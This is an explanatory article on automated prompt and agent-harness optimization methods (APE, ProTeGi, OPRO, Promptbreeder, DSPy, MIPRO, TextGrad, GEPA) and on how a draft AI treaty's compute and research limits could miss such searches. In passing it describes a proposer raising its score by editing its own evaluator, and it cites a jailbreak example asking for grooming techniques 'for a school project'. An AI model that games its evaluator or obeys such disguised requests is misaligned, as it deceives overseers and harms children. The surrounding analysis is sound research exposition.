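# Automated optimization of prompts and agent designs by AI systems, and the reach of AI research restrictions

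## What is optimized, and why some proposals would restrict research

Automated optimization of prompts and agent designs is the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems by rewriting the text and code around a language model, usually without changing the model itself. A program proposes a change, tests it on some tasks, compares the scores and repeats the process. Engineers have long done this by hand, but language models can now propose many of the changes. The gains can be large. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold performance gap on a single benchmark between different programs around the same fixed model. The subject also matters for policy because at least one detailed plan for halting dangerous AI development would restrict AI research as well as computing power, and would check compliance largely by keeping track of researchers.

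### The model and what surrounds it

A town might have an assistant that answers residents' questions about planning rules by searching a few thousand council documents. It is built around a language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. To set the weights, the developer trains the network by repeatedly running it on huge amounts of text, measuring how wrong its predictions are and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. The first and largest stage of training is called pre-training, and the later stages that adapt the model for conversation or reasoning are called post-training. Training effort is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference and does not change the weights.

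The council's engineers have probably never trained a model. They rent one and write a prompt, the text that directs its work. The prompt contains an instruction to answer only from the passages supplied, perhaps two sample answers, then the passages and the resident's question. One call to the model may not be enough. If a resident asks about "the thing between my garden and next door", a document search using those words will not match "fence". So the engineers add an earlier call, with its own prompt, that turns the question into search terms, and a later call that checks the answer against the passages. The whole sequence is called a pipeline.

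A harness is broader still. Lee and colleagues define it as the program around the model that tracks what has happened so far and decides what the model sees next. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) defines it more loosely as everything around a frozen model (one whose weights stay unchanged) that affects its score, including token budgets, retry rules and the parser that extracts the final answer from the output. In the planning assistant, the harness determines how many passages the search returns, whether a repealed by-law ranks below its replacement, and what happens when the search finds nothing. An agent is a model whose harness lets it take many steps with tools, choosing each step based on the result of the last.

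### The search problem

Suppose the council has a few hundred old questions with known answers. The engineers want the harness that gets the most of them right, and that will do equally well on next month's questions. In slightly different notation, the objective of Lee and colleagues is to find the harness with the highest average score $J$:

$$J(H) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid H, M, x}\big[\,r(x, \tau)\,\big]\Big], \qquad H^* = \arg\max_{H} J(H)$$

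Here $M$ is the model, which stays frozen throughout the optimization, $H$ is a candidate harness (in the simplest case a single prompt), and $x$ is a task from the distribution $D$, such as one resident's question. A rollout $\tau$ is one complete run, including all its searches and intermediate outputs, and $r$ is its score. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tasks, and the inner one averages over the model's randomness, since the model can answer the same question differently each time. $H^*$ is the harness with the highest average score.

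Training solves a similar problem by gradient descent. Weights are continuous quantities, so the training program can use calculus to find the direction in which a tiny change to each weight would reduce the error, then move them all a small step that way. Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. There is no word a hundredth of the way from "only" to "mainly", and a one-character edit to a Python file is more likely to break it than to improve it slightly. The score is often just right or wrong, and the document search in the middle of the pipeline is not differentiable. A customer who rents the model also usually lacks the access to its weights needed to compute gradients. (Someone with that access can tune the numerical vectors into which the model converts its prompt, but the result is a list of numbers rather than readable text.) This leaves trial and error, in which a language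 model can propose better changes than random editing would.

Any such search needs a space of candidates, which may be as narrow as the wording of one instruction. Lee and colleagues allow any single-file Python program that handles prompting, retrieval, memory and the order of calls. The search also needs limits on what it can change. In *HarnessTTT* (2026), the proposer, meaning the model or agent that writes new candidates, edits a private copy of the harness and has no access to the task program, the evaluator or the weights of the model that does the task. If the proposer had access to the evaluator, it could raise the score by editing the evaluator.

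Lee and colleagues use a commercial coding agent, Claude Code, as their proposer. With the planning assistant, such an agent might look through the assistant's wrong answers, find that most cite repealed by-laws, and add a date filter. The proposer can also be trained during the search. *HarnessTTT* does this while keeping the model that does the task frozen, so a search "with a frozen model" can still involve training elsewhere in the system.

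The scorer runs each candidate on a set of tasks and averages the results. This step uses the most compute, and doing fewer runs to save compute makes the scores noisier. *WHALE* (2026), for instance, uses one rollout per example during harness search. Suppose sixty harnesses all have a true success rate of 70%, and each is run once on fifty questions. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 84% by chance, and anyone who takes it at face value will report a 14-point gain that does not exist. Experimenters therefore separate the search set, which supplies all the feedback during the search, from the test set, which the proposer never sees and which they use only for the final measurement.

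Search methods differ most in how much information about past attempts they make available. Lee and colleagues estimate that earlier methods gave the proposer between 100 and 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of context per step, often just old prompts with their scores. Their own system stores the code, scores and full execution logs of every earlier candidate as files and lets the agent choose which to read. A single evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens. In their most demanding setting, the agent opened a median of 82 files per iteration.

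The last component is a selection rule. The simplest rule keeps a change if the score rises and discards it otherwise, so the search can get stuck on a design that no single edit improves. After each round, *WHALE* marks the highest scorer in the whole archive as accepted but keeps the rest available to build on. *HarnessTTT* alternates between the current best harness and one runner-up, preferably a candidate that scores within 2% of the top and adds a new component. Lee and colleagues set no rule for which earlier candidate to start from. When accuracy and cost both matter, they keep every harness that no other harness beats on both.

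In a typical run, the researchers' system evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations. They think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents got good enough, and they expect it to improve automatically as those agents improve.

### Why a limit on computing power leads to a limit on research

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names compute, algorithms and data as the inputs that drive frontier AI. Compute is the natural one to regulate because frontier training takes thousands of specialized, expensive chips, which inspectors can count. But algorithms and data can still improve under a cap on compute.

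The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit concerned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that tries to close this gap. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can proceed safely. They define superintelligence operationally as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They concede that there is no political will for such a treaty.

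The draft prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need advance notice, approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Further training of models that predate the agreement may not exceed $10^{23}$ FLOP. A version of the treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same limits. The ceiling is low by current standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs at probably more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues themselves note that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

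A second limit would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared and monitored facility. This would reinforce the first limit by making the upper threshold slow to reach with undeclared chips. At 8-bit precision and half utilization, 16 H100s perform about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second, so they would reach the lower threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach the upper one of $10^{24}$.

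That protection lasts only while $10^{24}$ FLOP produces roughly the capability it does today. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, the equivalent of a 16-chip limit is about five chips after one year and less than one after three, and they conclude that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They also worry about sudden jumps. They credit the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, or about two years of progress at once. They worry that a future innovation that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) might come with little warning. A method other than deep learning might also need far less compute. So the draft also restricts research that would materially advance toward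 superintelligence or undermine verification.

### How fast algorithms improve

Both of the draft's figures come from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which uses data on pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Neither figure is precise. The 95% interval for the transformer's saving is 3.3 to 45.7, and most newer estimates of the yearly rate are higher than 3.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first put 179 models on a common capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then relate a model's capability $C$ to its training compute $F$:

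$$C = k \log F + b$$

The slope $k$ measures how much capability rises with the log of compute, and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $\exp(\Delta b / k)$, which is about 6 with $k = 0.168$ and $\Delta b = 0.297$. The weakest input is $k$, which is estimated from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The factor is 4 using LLaMA 2 alone and 20 using LLaMA 3.1 alone, and the full range is 1 to 50. For the models with the best algorithms at each date, rather than the most capable models, the central estimate is 9.

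MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, between 16× and 60× per year for models from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. Epoch AI lists that post under the name Scher, so the draft's first author apparently decided within weeks that the draft's figure was far too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is 10× per year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and he warns that his answer might change from one day to the next.

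The table shows how long it would take for a capability that needs $10^{24}$ FLOP today to need only $10^{22}$ FLOP, the draft's reporting threshold, if each rate held steady.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from $10^{24}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (the draft) | 3× | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2 years |
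| MIRI, December 2025 | 16–60× | 1.1–1.7 years |

The assumption of a steady rate is doubtful, though, especially under a compute cap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations one at a time from a small transformer and found that most had saved less than a factor of two. The big savings came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. They estimated that the transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, was about 77-fold with 2017 levels of compute and 352-fold with 2023 levels. If they are right, much of the measured progress came from ever larger training runs, which the treaty would forbid, and progress under the cap would be slower than the historical average. Their evidence for the largest scales is thin, because their models had at most 29 million parameters and, as Ho points out, the results extrapolate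 over five orders of magnitude of compute beyond the experiments. Ho also suspects that much of the gain came from better data, including synthetic data from larger models. Existing large models could still produce such data under a cap on new training.

There is still reason to worry about algorithms despite this dispute, but the number 3 deserves little weight. A more awkward problem for the draft is that all of these rates measure savings in training compute, and a better harness for a frozen model requires no training of that model. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters. A search over prompts and code that leaves all parameters unchanged uses inference compute but adds nothing to the training count, whether the threshold is $10^{22}$ or $10^{24}$. Scher and colleagues accept that AI able to automate much of AI development would warrant controls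 on inference too, but say their framework concentrates on training.

So the draft would have to rely on its restriction on research, which it would enforce through interviews, employment records and whistleblowers. These methods all presuppose a person who knows what the research was. Most automated searches will tune something like the planning assistant, and the draft expressly permits research on specific applications. The hard case is a search that makes a general-purpose agent markedly more capable. It is unclear how the rule would apply if a program found the improvement while running overnight and nobody had the idea.

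## Search for better instructions for a single prompt

The narrowest of these searches changes only the wording of one instruction in the harness. Researchers developed the main methods between November 2022 and September 2023 on models that are now obsolete, but they are still in use. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026), for example, uses two of the methods as baselines. The methods differ mainly in what information the proposer receives before it writes an instruction.

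### Guessing an instruction from examples

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu et al., 2022) introduces Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which starts from a few solved examples and no instruction. The program shows the examples to a language model and asks what instruction would have produced those answers. It samples many guesses, puts each one in front of training questions, and measures how often the target model answers correctly. To save compute, it first tries every guess on a small batch of questions, drops those that score poorly, and tests the rest on more questions. It returns the instruction with the highest score.

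Zhou and colleagues tested APE on 24 short language tasks with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, using five example pairs per task. APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 tasks. Averaged over the middle half of the results, APE's instructions scored 0.810 and the human-written ones scored 0.749.

They also tried a loop that asks the model to reword the best instructions and then scores the rewordings. The pool as a whole improved, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, perhaps because a request for a paraphrase gives the proposer no information about what was wrong with the original. They therefore left the loop off by default.

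### Criticizing the errors

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) supply that hint in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. Their method, ProTeGi, starts from a draft prompt and some labelled examples. In each round it collects the prompt's errors, asks a language model to explain them, and asks for a new prompt that fixes the problem.

An invented example shows one round. Suppose the council with the planning assistant also wants to pick out objections to planning applications from its inbox. An engineer writes "Is this message an objection? Answer yes or no." With this prompt the model classifies 28 of 40 labelled messages correctly. The program takes three of the twelve errors:

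- "I've nothing against the extension in principle, but it would leave my kitchen in the dark." The right label is yes, and the model answered no.
- "What is the deadline for objecting to the flats on Mill Road?" The right label is no, and the model answered yes.
- "The builders at number 9 start at six every morning and it has to stop." The right label is no, because the complaint is about work already under way. The model answered yes.

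The program sends the prompt and the errors to a language model and asks why the prompt could have failed. The reply might be: "The prompt does not define an objection, so the classifier relies on the word 'object' or an angry tone." A second request includes this criticism and asks for improved prompts. Suppose two come back:

- Revision A: "Does the writer give a reason to refuse or change a proposed development? Questions about procedure and complaints about work already under way do not count. Answer yes or no."
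- Revision B: "Is the writer unhappy about a building or a proposed building? Answer yes or no."

On the same 40 messages, A gets 34 right and B gets 30. B still fails on the noisy builders. If the program could keep only one prompt, it would keep A. But A's lead of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 9 points if the errors are independent, so a new batch of 40 messages could reverse the order.

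This is one reason to use beam search, which carries several candidates into the next round instead of only the leader. Pryzant and colleagues keep four prompts for six rounds. Each prompt produces a set of edits and paraphrases, from which the program samples eight, so a full round compares up to 32 candidates. On a task that involved spotting attempts to break an AI system's rules (jailbreaks), beam search reached an F1 score of 0.85, against 0.82 for a search that followed only the leader. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses.)

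Testing 32 candidates on every example would be expensive. Pryzant and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has a fixed number of coins and wants to find the best-paying slot machine. One of their rules always tests next the prompt $p$ with the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

where $Q(p)$ is the prompt's average score so far, $N(p)$ is the number of examples already spent on it, $t$ counts the rounds of testing, and $c$ sets how much to favour prompts with few tests. The rule seldom returns to a prompt that still has a poor score after many tests. With an average of 50 tests per prompt, this rule produced a final score of 0.85 on the jailbreak task, against 0.77 when every candidate got the same number. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes a later method, TRIPLE, that applies the same idea to a fixed pool of prompts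 written in advance.

On four classification tasks, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompt by 15.3% on average and on an APE-style search by 3.9%. The 15.3% gain is weak evidence about how ProTeGi compares with careful prompt writing, because engineers had written the starting prompts in one quick pass. The samples were also small, with 50 examples for development and 150 for testing, and the reported score is the highest among the prompts in the final beam. When Pryzant and colleagues repeated the comparison with APE's approach twelve times on a smaller budget, ProTeGi was 1 to 5 accuracy points ahead. Scores peaked after about three rounds.

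The comparison with gradient descent is loose because a written criticism, unlike a true gradient, is only a guess at the right direction. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) rejects the comparison in its title.

### Showing the proposer its past scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), which leaves the model to infer why some instructions score better than others. OPRO needs a starting instruction and a training set for scoring instructions. At each step, the program shows the model the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from worst to best, along with three solved examples, and asks for a new instruction that scores as high as possible. It makes this request eight times, scores the new instructions and updates the list. By default, it runs for 200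 steps and returns the best instruction it has found.

Their best-known result is on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. PaLM 2-L, a Google model with only pre-training, solved the problems, and a version tuned to follow instructions wrote the candidates. Each candidate was scored on about 260 training problems, so a full run could need more than 400,000 answers. The search started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on those problems. It reached "Let's do the math!" (78.2%) at step 6 and "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." at step 107.

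On the 1,319 test problems, that phrase scored 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for the standard human-written phrase, "Let's think step by step". Yang and colleagues picked the winner by its test score, which favours phrases that scored well by chance, but with so many problems chance probably accounts for only a point or two of the 8.4-point gap.

The gain was smaller on text-bison, a related model that Google had already tuned to follow instructions.

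| Instruction | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 56.8% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| Best phrase from OPRO for that model | 80.2% | 68.5% |

The meanings of the phrases do not easily explain these results. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4% on PaLM 2-L, 22 points below the similar phrase written by humans. The success of the "deep breath" phrase is therefore weak evidence that the model responds to encouragement. The search probably found a string of words that happened to prompt long, careful solutions in that one model.

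The past scores helped the search. When Yang and colleagues asked for 50 instructions in a single step, none beat the starting phrase, which scored 60.8% on the test problems. When they asked for eight instructions in each of five steps, one scored 76.3%. Zhou and colleagues had found almost no benefit from repeated rounds, but they only paraphrased the highest-scoring instructions in each round.

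### Evolving the editing instructions

The methods so far all request new prompts with fixed wording written by their designers. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) also searches over the wording of the request. It starts from a one-line description of the task and a stock of editing instructions, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." From these it builds a population of 50 units, each typically containing two task prompts and one editing instruction.

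The program then repeatedly picks two units, scores both on 100 random training questions, and overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. If $P$ is a task prompt, $M$ an editing instruction and $H$ a fixed request to improve editing instructions, the two basic alterations are

$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$$

where the plus sign joins two texts. The first alteration edits the prompt. The second edits the editing instruction, and the program then uses the new version on the prompt. An editing instruction that tends to produce better prompts therefore survives along with them. After 20 to 30 generations, the output is the best unit.

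On GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% with a prompt that contained little more than the word "SOLUTION". On a hate-speech task, it evolved two long prompts that scored 89%, against 80% for a one-line prompt written by a person. Removing the steps that edit the editing instructions made results worse in nearly all tests. The self-improvement is narrow, however, because $H$, the selection rule and the scorer never change. Fernando and colleagues also point out that the system adapts only the content of prompts, not the procedure that applies them.

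They also disagree with Yang and colleagues about whether giving the model scores helps. In their preliminary experiments, the model could not interpret the scores and copied entries from the list, while Yang and colleagues found that OPRO worked better with scores than without them. Both teams used PaLM 2-L, so the difference may come from how each structured its prompt.

### How much room newer models leave

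The OPRO table suggests why similar gains are harder to find now. With no instruction, PaLM 2-L solved 34% of the problems, which left room for the right phrase to add 46 points. Text-bison started at 57%, and the best phrase added 12 points. Developers have since trained most models to write out their working without being told to, which removes the easiest improvement.

In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) found no average gain from prompt optimization on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model. They compared several techniques on six datasets covering arithmetic, logic, common sense and fact-checking, with 200 test questions from each. Their optimizer, which revised prompts in response to errors much as ProTeGi does, averaged between 74.0% and 74.3% depending on how many examples it had, compared with 74.5% for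 a plain instruction. Putting 200 solved examples in the prompt gave 77.8%, and retrieving the five most similar examples for each question from a pool of 300 gave 78.3%.

This is a fair warning but a weak test of what optimization can do. Krazius and colleagues ran the search for only three iterations and each configuration only once. Their significance tests compare the best and second-best configurations on each dataset instead of directly comparing the optimizer with the plain instruction. The standard error of each six-dataset average is about 1.2 points, so the study could easily miss a gain of a point or two. The plain prompts also instructed the model to give only its answer, and the optimizer was instructed to preserve the output format. That presumably ruled out asking the model to reason in writing first, as most of the successful GSM8K phrases seem to do.

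### When noise hides the better prompt

Even where a better prompt exists, the search may not identify it. Suppose one prompt has a true success rate of 74% and another 70%. If the program tests each on a separate batch of 50 questions, the worse prompt will score higher about a third of the time, counting half the ties. Cutting that to one time in twenty would take about 680 questions per prompt. Testing both prompts on the same questions usually reduces this error, because some questions are hard whatever the prompt, but the model's answers still vary randomly.

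Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, put this into a formula. Take $N$ candidate prompts and a single question, and let the model answer the question $M$ times with each. Each prompt has a true success rate $p$. Let $V$ be the average of $p(1-p)$ over the prompts, which measures how much single answers vary, and let $D$ be the variance of the true success rates. The expected variance of the measured scores is then

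$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\frac{V}{M} \;+\; D$$

The first term is noise from the model's varying answers, and it shrinks as $M$ grows. The second is the real difference between prompts, which the search is meant to detect. If two prompts succeed 50% and 60% of the time, the noise is about six times as large as the real difference with eight answers per prompt. With 128 answers per prompt, the real difference is about two and a half times as large as the noise.

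Gao and colleagues found that a larger training set can make it harder to tell which prompt is better, even though more questions also reduce the noise. In a mixed set of problems, many of the differences between prompts cancel out. Suppose prompt A solves one question 60% of the time and another 20% of the time, while prompt B does the reverse. Either question alone separates the prompts clearly, but both prompts average 40% over the two questions, so the search has no basis for choosing between them.

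They tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy, with fixed weights, answered the questions. A second copy wrote system prompts (standing instructions placed before every question), and the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and IFBench, a test of whether a model obeys precise constraints on its output. Their own method, p1, first measures how much the prompt affects the score on different subsets of questions, then trains only on a subset where the effect is largest.

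| Method | AIME 2025 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| GEPA, an evolutionary optimizer | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, all training questions | 47.2% | 39.5% |
| p1, best subset | 54.0% (2 questions) | 37.4% (16 questions) |

Optimizing the prompt on two well-chosen AIME training questions raised the score by 7 points, while using all 30 gave no useful signal. The resulting prompt instructed the model to think aloud and include its doubts and dead ends. It also raised the score on the 2026 competition from 54.4% to 62.2%. On IFBench, the full set worked better and small subsets led to overfitting, because a prompt that helps with one question tends to help with the others.

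The choice of subset is unreliable. The second-ranked pair of AIME questions gave 50.1%, and training on one question alone gave 45.0%, which is below the starting score. With a smaller model of 1.7 billion parameters, the best pair added only 1.4 points. Finding the pair also takes a lot of computation. To study the variance, Gao and colleagues ran 16 prompts on every training question, with 128 answers each, for a total of 61,440 answers on AIME. The experiment is still good evidence that a better prompt can exist even when a search fails to find one.

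### Scorers and proposers

A large sample does not fix a scorer that measures the wrong thing. Zhou and colleagues chose instructions by testing them without examples in the prompt. On three of their 24 tasks, adding examples afterwards made performance worse, and they suspected that the instructions had become too specialized. When they scored the candidates with examples in place, the results were as good or slightly better on every task but one. Arithmetic is easy to score because each answer is right or wrong. A council that wanted polite, complete replies to residents would have to turn those qualities into a score, and the search would favor instructions that raised the score even if the replies got worse in ways it did not measure.

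The proposer must also write something worth testing. In one round of ProTeGi, the starting prompt failed to flag a message that asked for common child-grooming techniques "for my school project". The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the revision asked the model to detect messages about child grooming. That revision might fix the example, but it would abandon the task of detecting jailbreaks. A reasonable set of test messages would expose the mistake, but only after the program had used compute to test it.

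*Revisiting OPRO* (2024) found more persistent trouble with Meta's LLaMA-2 models on GSM8K. With OPRO's phrase instead of the human one, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 24.3% to 29.8%, but the 13-billion-parameter model did slightly worse. The 70-billion-parameter model fell from 39.4% to 28.0% with the phrase "The correlation is present", which has no obvious connection with arithmetic. Results depend on more than the general ability of the model writing the phrases, however. In the original OPRO experiments, GPT-4's best phrase for PaLM 2-L scored 74.5%, almost 6 points less than the best phrase from PaLM 2-L's own tuned version.

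If the model proposing prompts is competent, much of an optimizer's complexity may be unnecessary. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested a plain version of APE that shows a frozen model random examples, collects its suggested prompts and keeps the one with the best validation score. When this method replaced the reinforcement learning in an optimizer called StablePrompt, it came within half a point of the original's accuracy at about a third of the cost. It also matched GEPA's average accuracy on GPT-4.1-mini with 55% fewer rollouts. Chen argues that papers may credit a clever update rule with gains that come from trying more candidates, and recommends that papers on new optimizers report costs and include this simple method as a control.

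Chen's results and the OPRO comparison may be compatible, although they seem to conflict. On PaLM 2-L, small wording changes moved the score by 20 points or more, and knowing which phrases had worked was valuable. Newer models seem less sensitive to wording, and a decent proposer may get close to the best available prompt within a few tries. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) replaces repeated trials with a method that computes statistics over a fixed collection of past rollouts and infers an improved prompt from them in a single pass.

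## Optimizing pipelines of several prompts

With a single prompt, the scorer evaluates that prompt's output, but with a pipeline of several calls it evaluates only the final answer. Suppose the planning assistant tells a resident the wrong height limit for "the thing between my garden and next door". The first call may have turned the question into search terms about hedges, so the search missed the rule on fences. Or the search may have found the rule and the second call misread it. Or the second call may have answered correctly at first, but the last call, which checks answers against the passages, rejected that answer. In each case the final answer doesn't match the council's answer key, so an optimizer cannot tell from the score which prompt to change.

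This is the credit assignment problem. Labels for every step would solve it, but the council has only the answers to old questions, not a list of ideal search terms. Testing one changed prompt at a time is also unreliable, because the steps depend on one another. If the search still returns the wrong passages, a better answering prompt may not improve the final answers, and a program that tested it alone would then discard it.

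### Declaring what each step does

*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) presented a programming framework that separates what each step does from the wording of its prompt. The engineer declares each step's inputs and outputs and connects the steps with ordinary Python code. For the planning assistant, the declarations might include `question -> search_terms` and `passages, question -> answer`. DSPy turns each declaration into a working prompt, using the names as hints, so `english_document -> french_translation` produces a request for a translation. The engineer can replace a plain call with one that asks the model to write out its reasoning first, without changing the declaration.

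An optimizer then improves the prompts. It needs the program, some training inputs and a metric. If it needs labels at all, it usually needs them only for the final output. If the engineers add a step, they rerun the optimizer instead of rewriting the prompts by hand.

The first DSPy optimizers mainly chose demonstrations, the worked examples that go into a prompt. They ran the whole pipeline on old questions, and whenever the final answer was right, they kept each step's input and output as an example for that step. The council would get example search terms without anyone having to write them. The method assumes that a right answer came from good intermediate steps, but this is not always true. If the model could give the fence rule without the search results, useless search terms would also become an example.

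With GPT-3.5, Khattab and colleagues raised accuracy from 33% to 82% on math word problems and from 32% to 46% on questions that require information from several documents. These gains come partly from changes to the structure of the programs, such as added reasoning steps, so they can't be attributed to the optimizer alone.

### Learning from scores which combination works

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) extended the search to instructions with an optimizer called MIPRO. DSPy now includes a later version, MIPROv2. MIPRO first collects several alternative sets of demonstrations for each step from successful runs of the pipeline. A proposer model then writes several instructions for each step, using a summary of the training data, a summary of the pipeline's code and some of the demonstrations to understand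 what the step is for.

It remains to choose one instruction and one set of demonstrations for every step. In MIPROv2's heaviest preset there are 18 of each, which makes 324 pairs per step and about 34 million combinations for a pipeline of three steps. MIPRO can test only a tiny fraction of them, so it builds a statistical model of the scores so far. The model, a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, divides past trials into a good group and the rest. For a choice $c$, such as using instruction 3 in the search step, it favours a high value of

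$$\frac{\ell(c)}{g(c)}$$

where $\ell(c)$ is the estimated frequency of $c$ among the good trials and $g(c)$ is its frequency among the others. Suppose the program has tested 40 combinations and counts the best ten as good. If instruction 3 appears in six of those ten and in six of the other 30, the ratio is roughly 0.6/0.2, or 3, and the program will try that instruction more often. It has given the instruction credit without ever judging the search terms themselves. MIPRO's version of the estimator also models choices jointly, so it can detect an instruction that helps only in combination with another.

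Each trial uses a small random batch of tasks. Periodically, MIPRO takes the combination with the best average score so far and runs it on the full training set. At the end, it returns the combination that scored best on the full set.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also tried changing one step at a time, which worked no better and took much longer. Another variant adapted OPRO by showing the proposer each prompt's earlier wordings with the whole pipeline's score, as if that prompt alone had determined it. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, MIPRO beat the baselines on five of seven pipelines, by as much as 13% in accuracy. Good demonstrations were often essential for the largest gains, while instructions mattered more on tasks with conditional rules. Optimizing both generally worked best.

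However, MIPRO writes all its instructions before it starts comparing combinations. If no candidate instruction for the answering step mentions the dates of by-laws, its statistical search can only select the least bad one.

### Passing criticism back through the steps

*TextGrad* (2024) uses a language model to work out how each text in a pipeline contributed to problems in the final output. It treats the pipeline as a graph in which pieces of text, including the prompts, feed into later ones. A model first criticizes the final output, and the program then works backwards through the graph. For each text $u$ that helped to produce a later text $v$, the program asks a model for feedback on $u$, given how $u$ led to $v$ and the criticism of $v$.

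In the planning assistant, the first criticism might be that the answer quotes a rule about hedges. The next, one step back, would be that none of the passages mentions fences. The last might be that the first prompt lets the model guess what "the thing" is instead of telling it to search for every kind of boundary. Another call then rewrites the prompt to address that criticism.

TextGrad takes its name from backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. Backpropagation relies on the chain rule, which for single numbers is

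$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\cdot\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}$$

where $L$ is the error. The result states exactly how fast the error changes with $u$. TextGrad visits the steps in the same order, but in place of the product it has a model's written opinion. The opinion has no size, and it may blame the wrong step. A mistake near the end of the pipeline can then misdirect all the criticism of earlier steps. Repeated criticisms do not add up as numbers do either. As *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) explains, the program just joins the texts together. The critic is also typically a stronger model than the one that runs the pipeline, so some of the improvement may come from what the stronger model knows.

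TextGrad has no built-in check that a criticism is right. *TextualVerifier* (2025) adds one that breaks the reasoning into steps, generates variants and takes a majority vote. It raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4% but required about six extra model calls. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* found that methods of this type often improved performance in its experiments, but that the gradient analogy did not accurately explain how they behaved. An engineer can therefore use them as a structured way to ask for criticism without expecting them to converge as gradient descent does.

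### How GEPA revises a pipeline

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, also relies on written criticism, but it tests every revision and keeps a varied pool of candidates. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a pipeline of simple prompts, a scorer and a budget of rollouts. They split the search set into training tasks, which the proposer can read, and validation tasks, which supply only scores. GEPA runs the starting pipeline on every validation task and then repeats the following cycle:

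1. Pick a pipeline from the pool of candidates.
2. Pick one of its prompts, taking each prompt in turn.
3. Run the pipeline on three training tasks and record what each step received and produced.
4. Show a language model the prompt, the matching part of the record and any comments from the scorer, and ask for a better prompt.
5. Run the revised pipeline on the same three tasks, and discard the revision unless the score has risen.
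6. Run a surviving revision on all the validation tasks and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

GEPA edits the prompts in turn, without first identifying which one caused the failures. The model in step 4 therefore only has to analyze how the current prompt may have contributed to them. If that prompt didn't contribute, the revision will probably fail in step 5, and the attempt will have used six rollouts.

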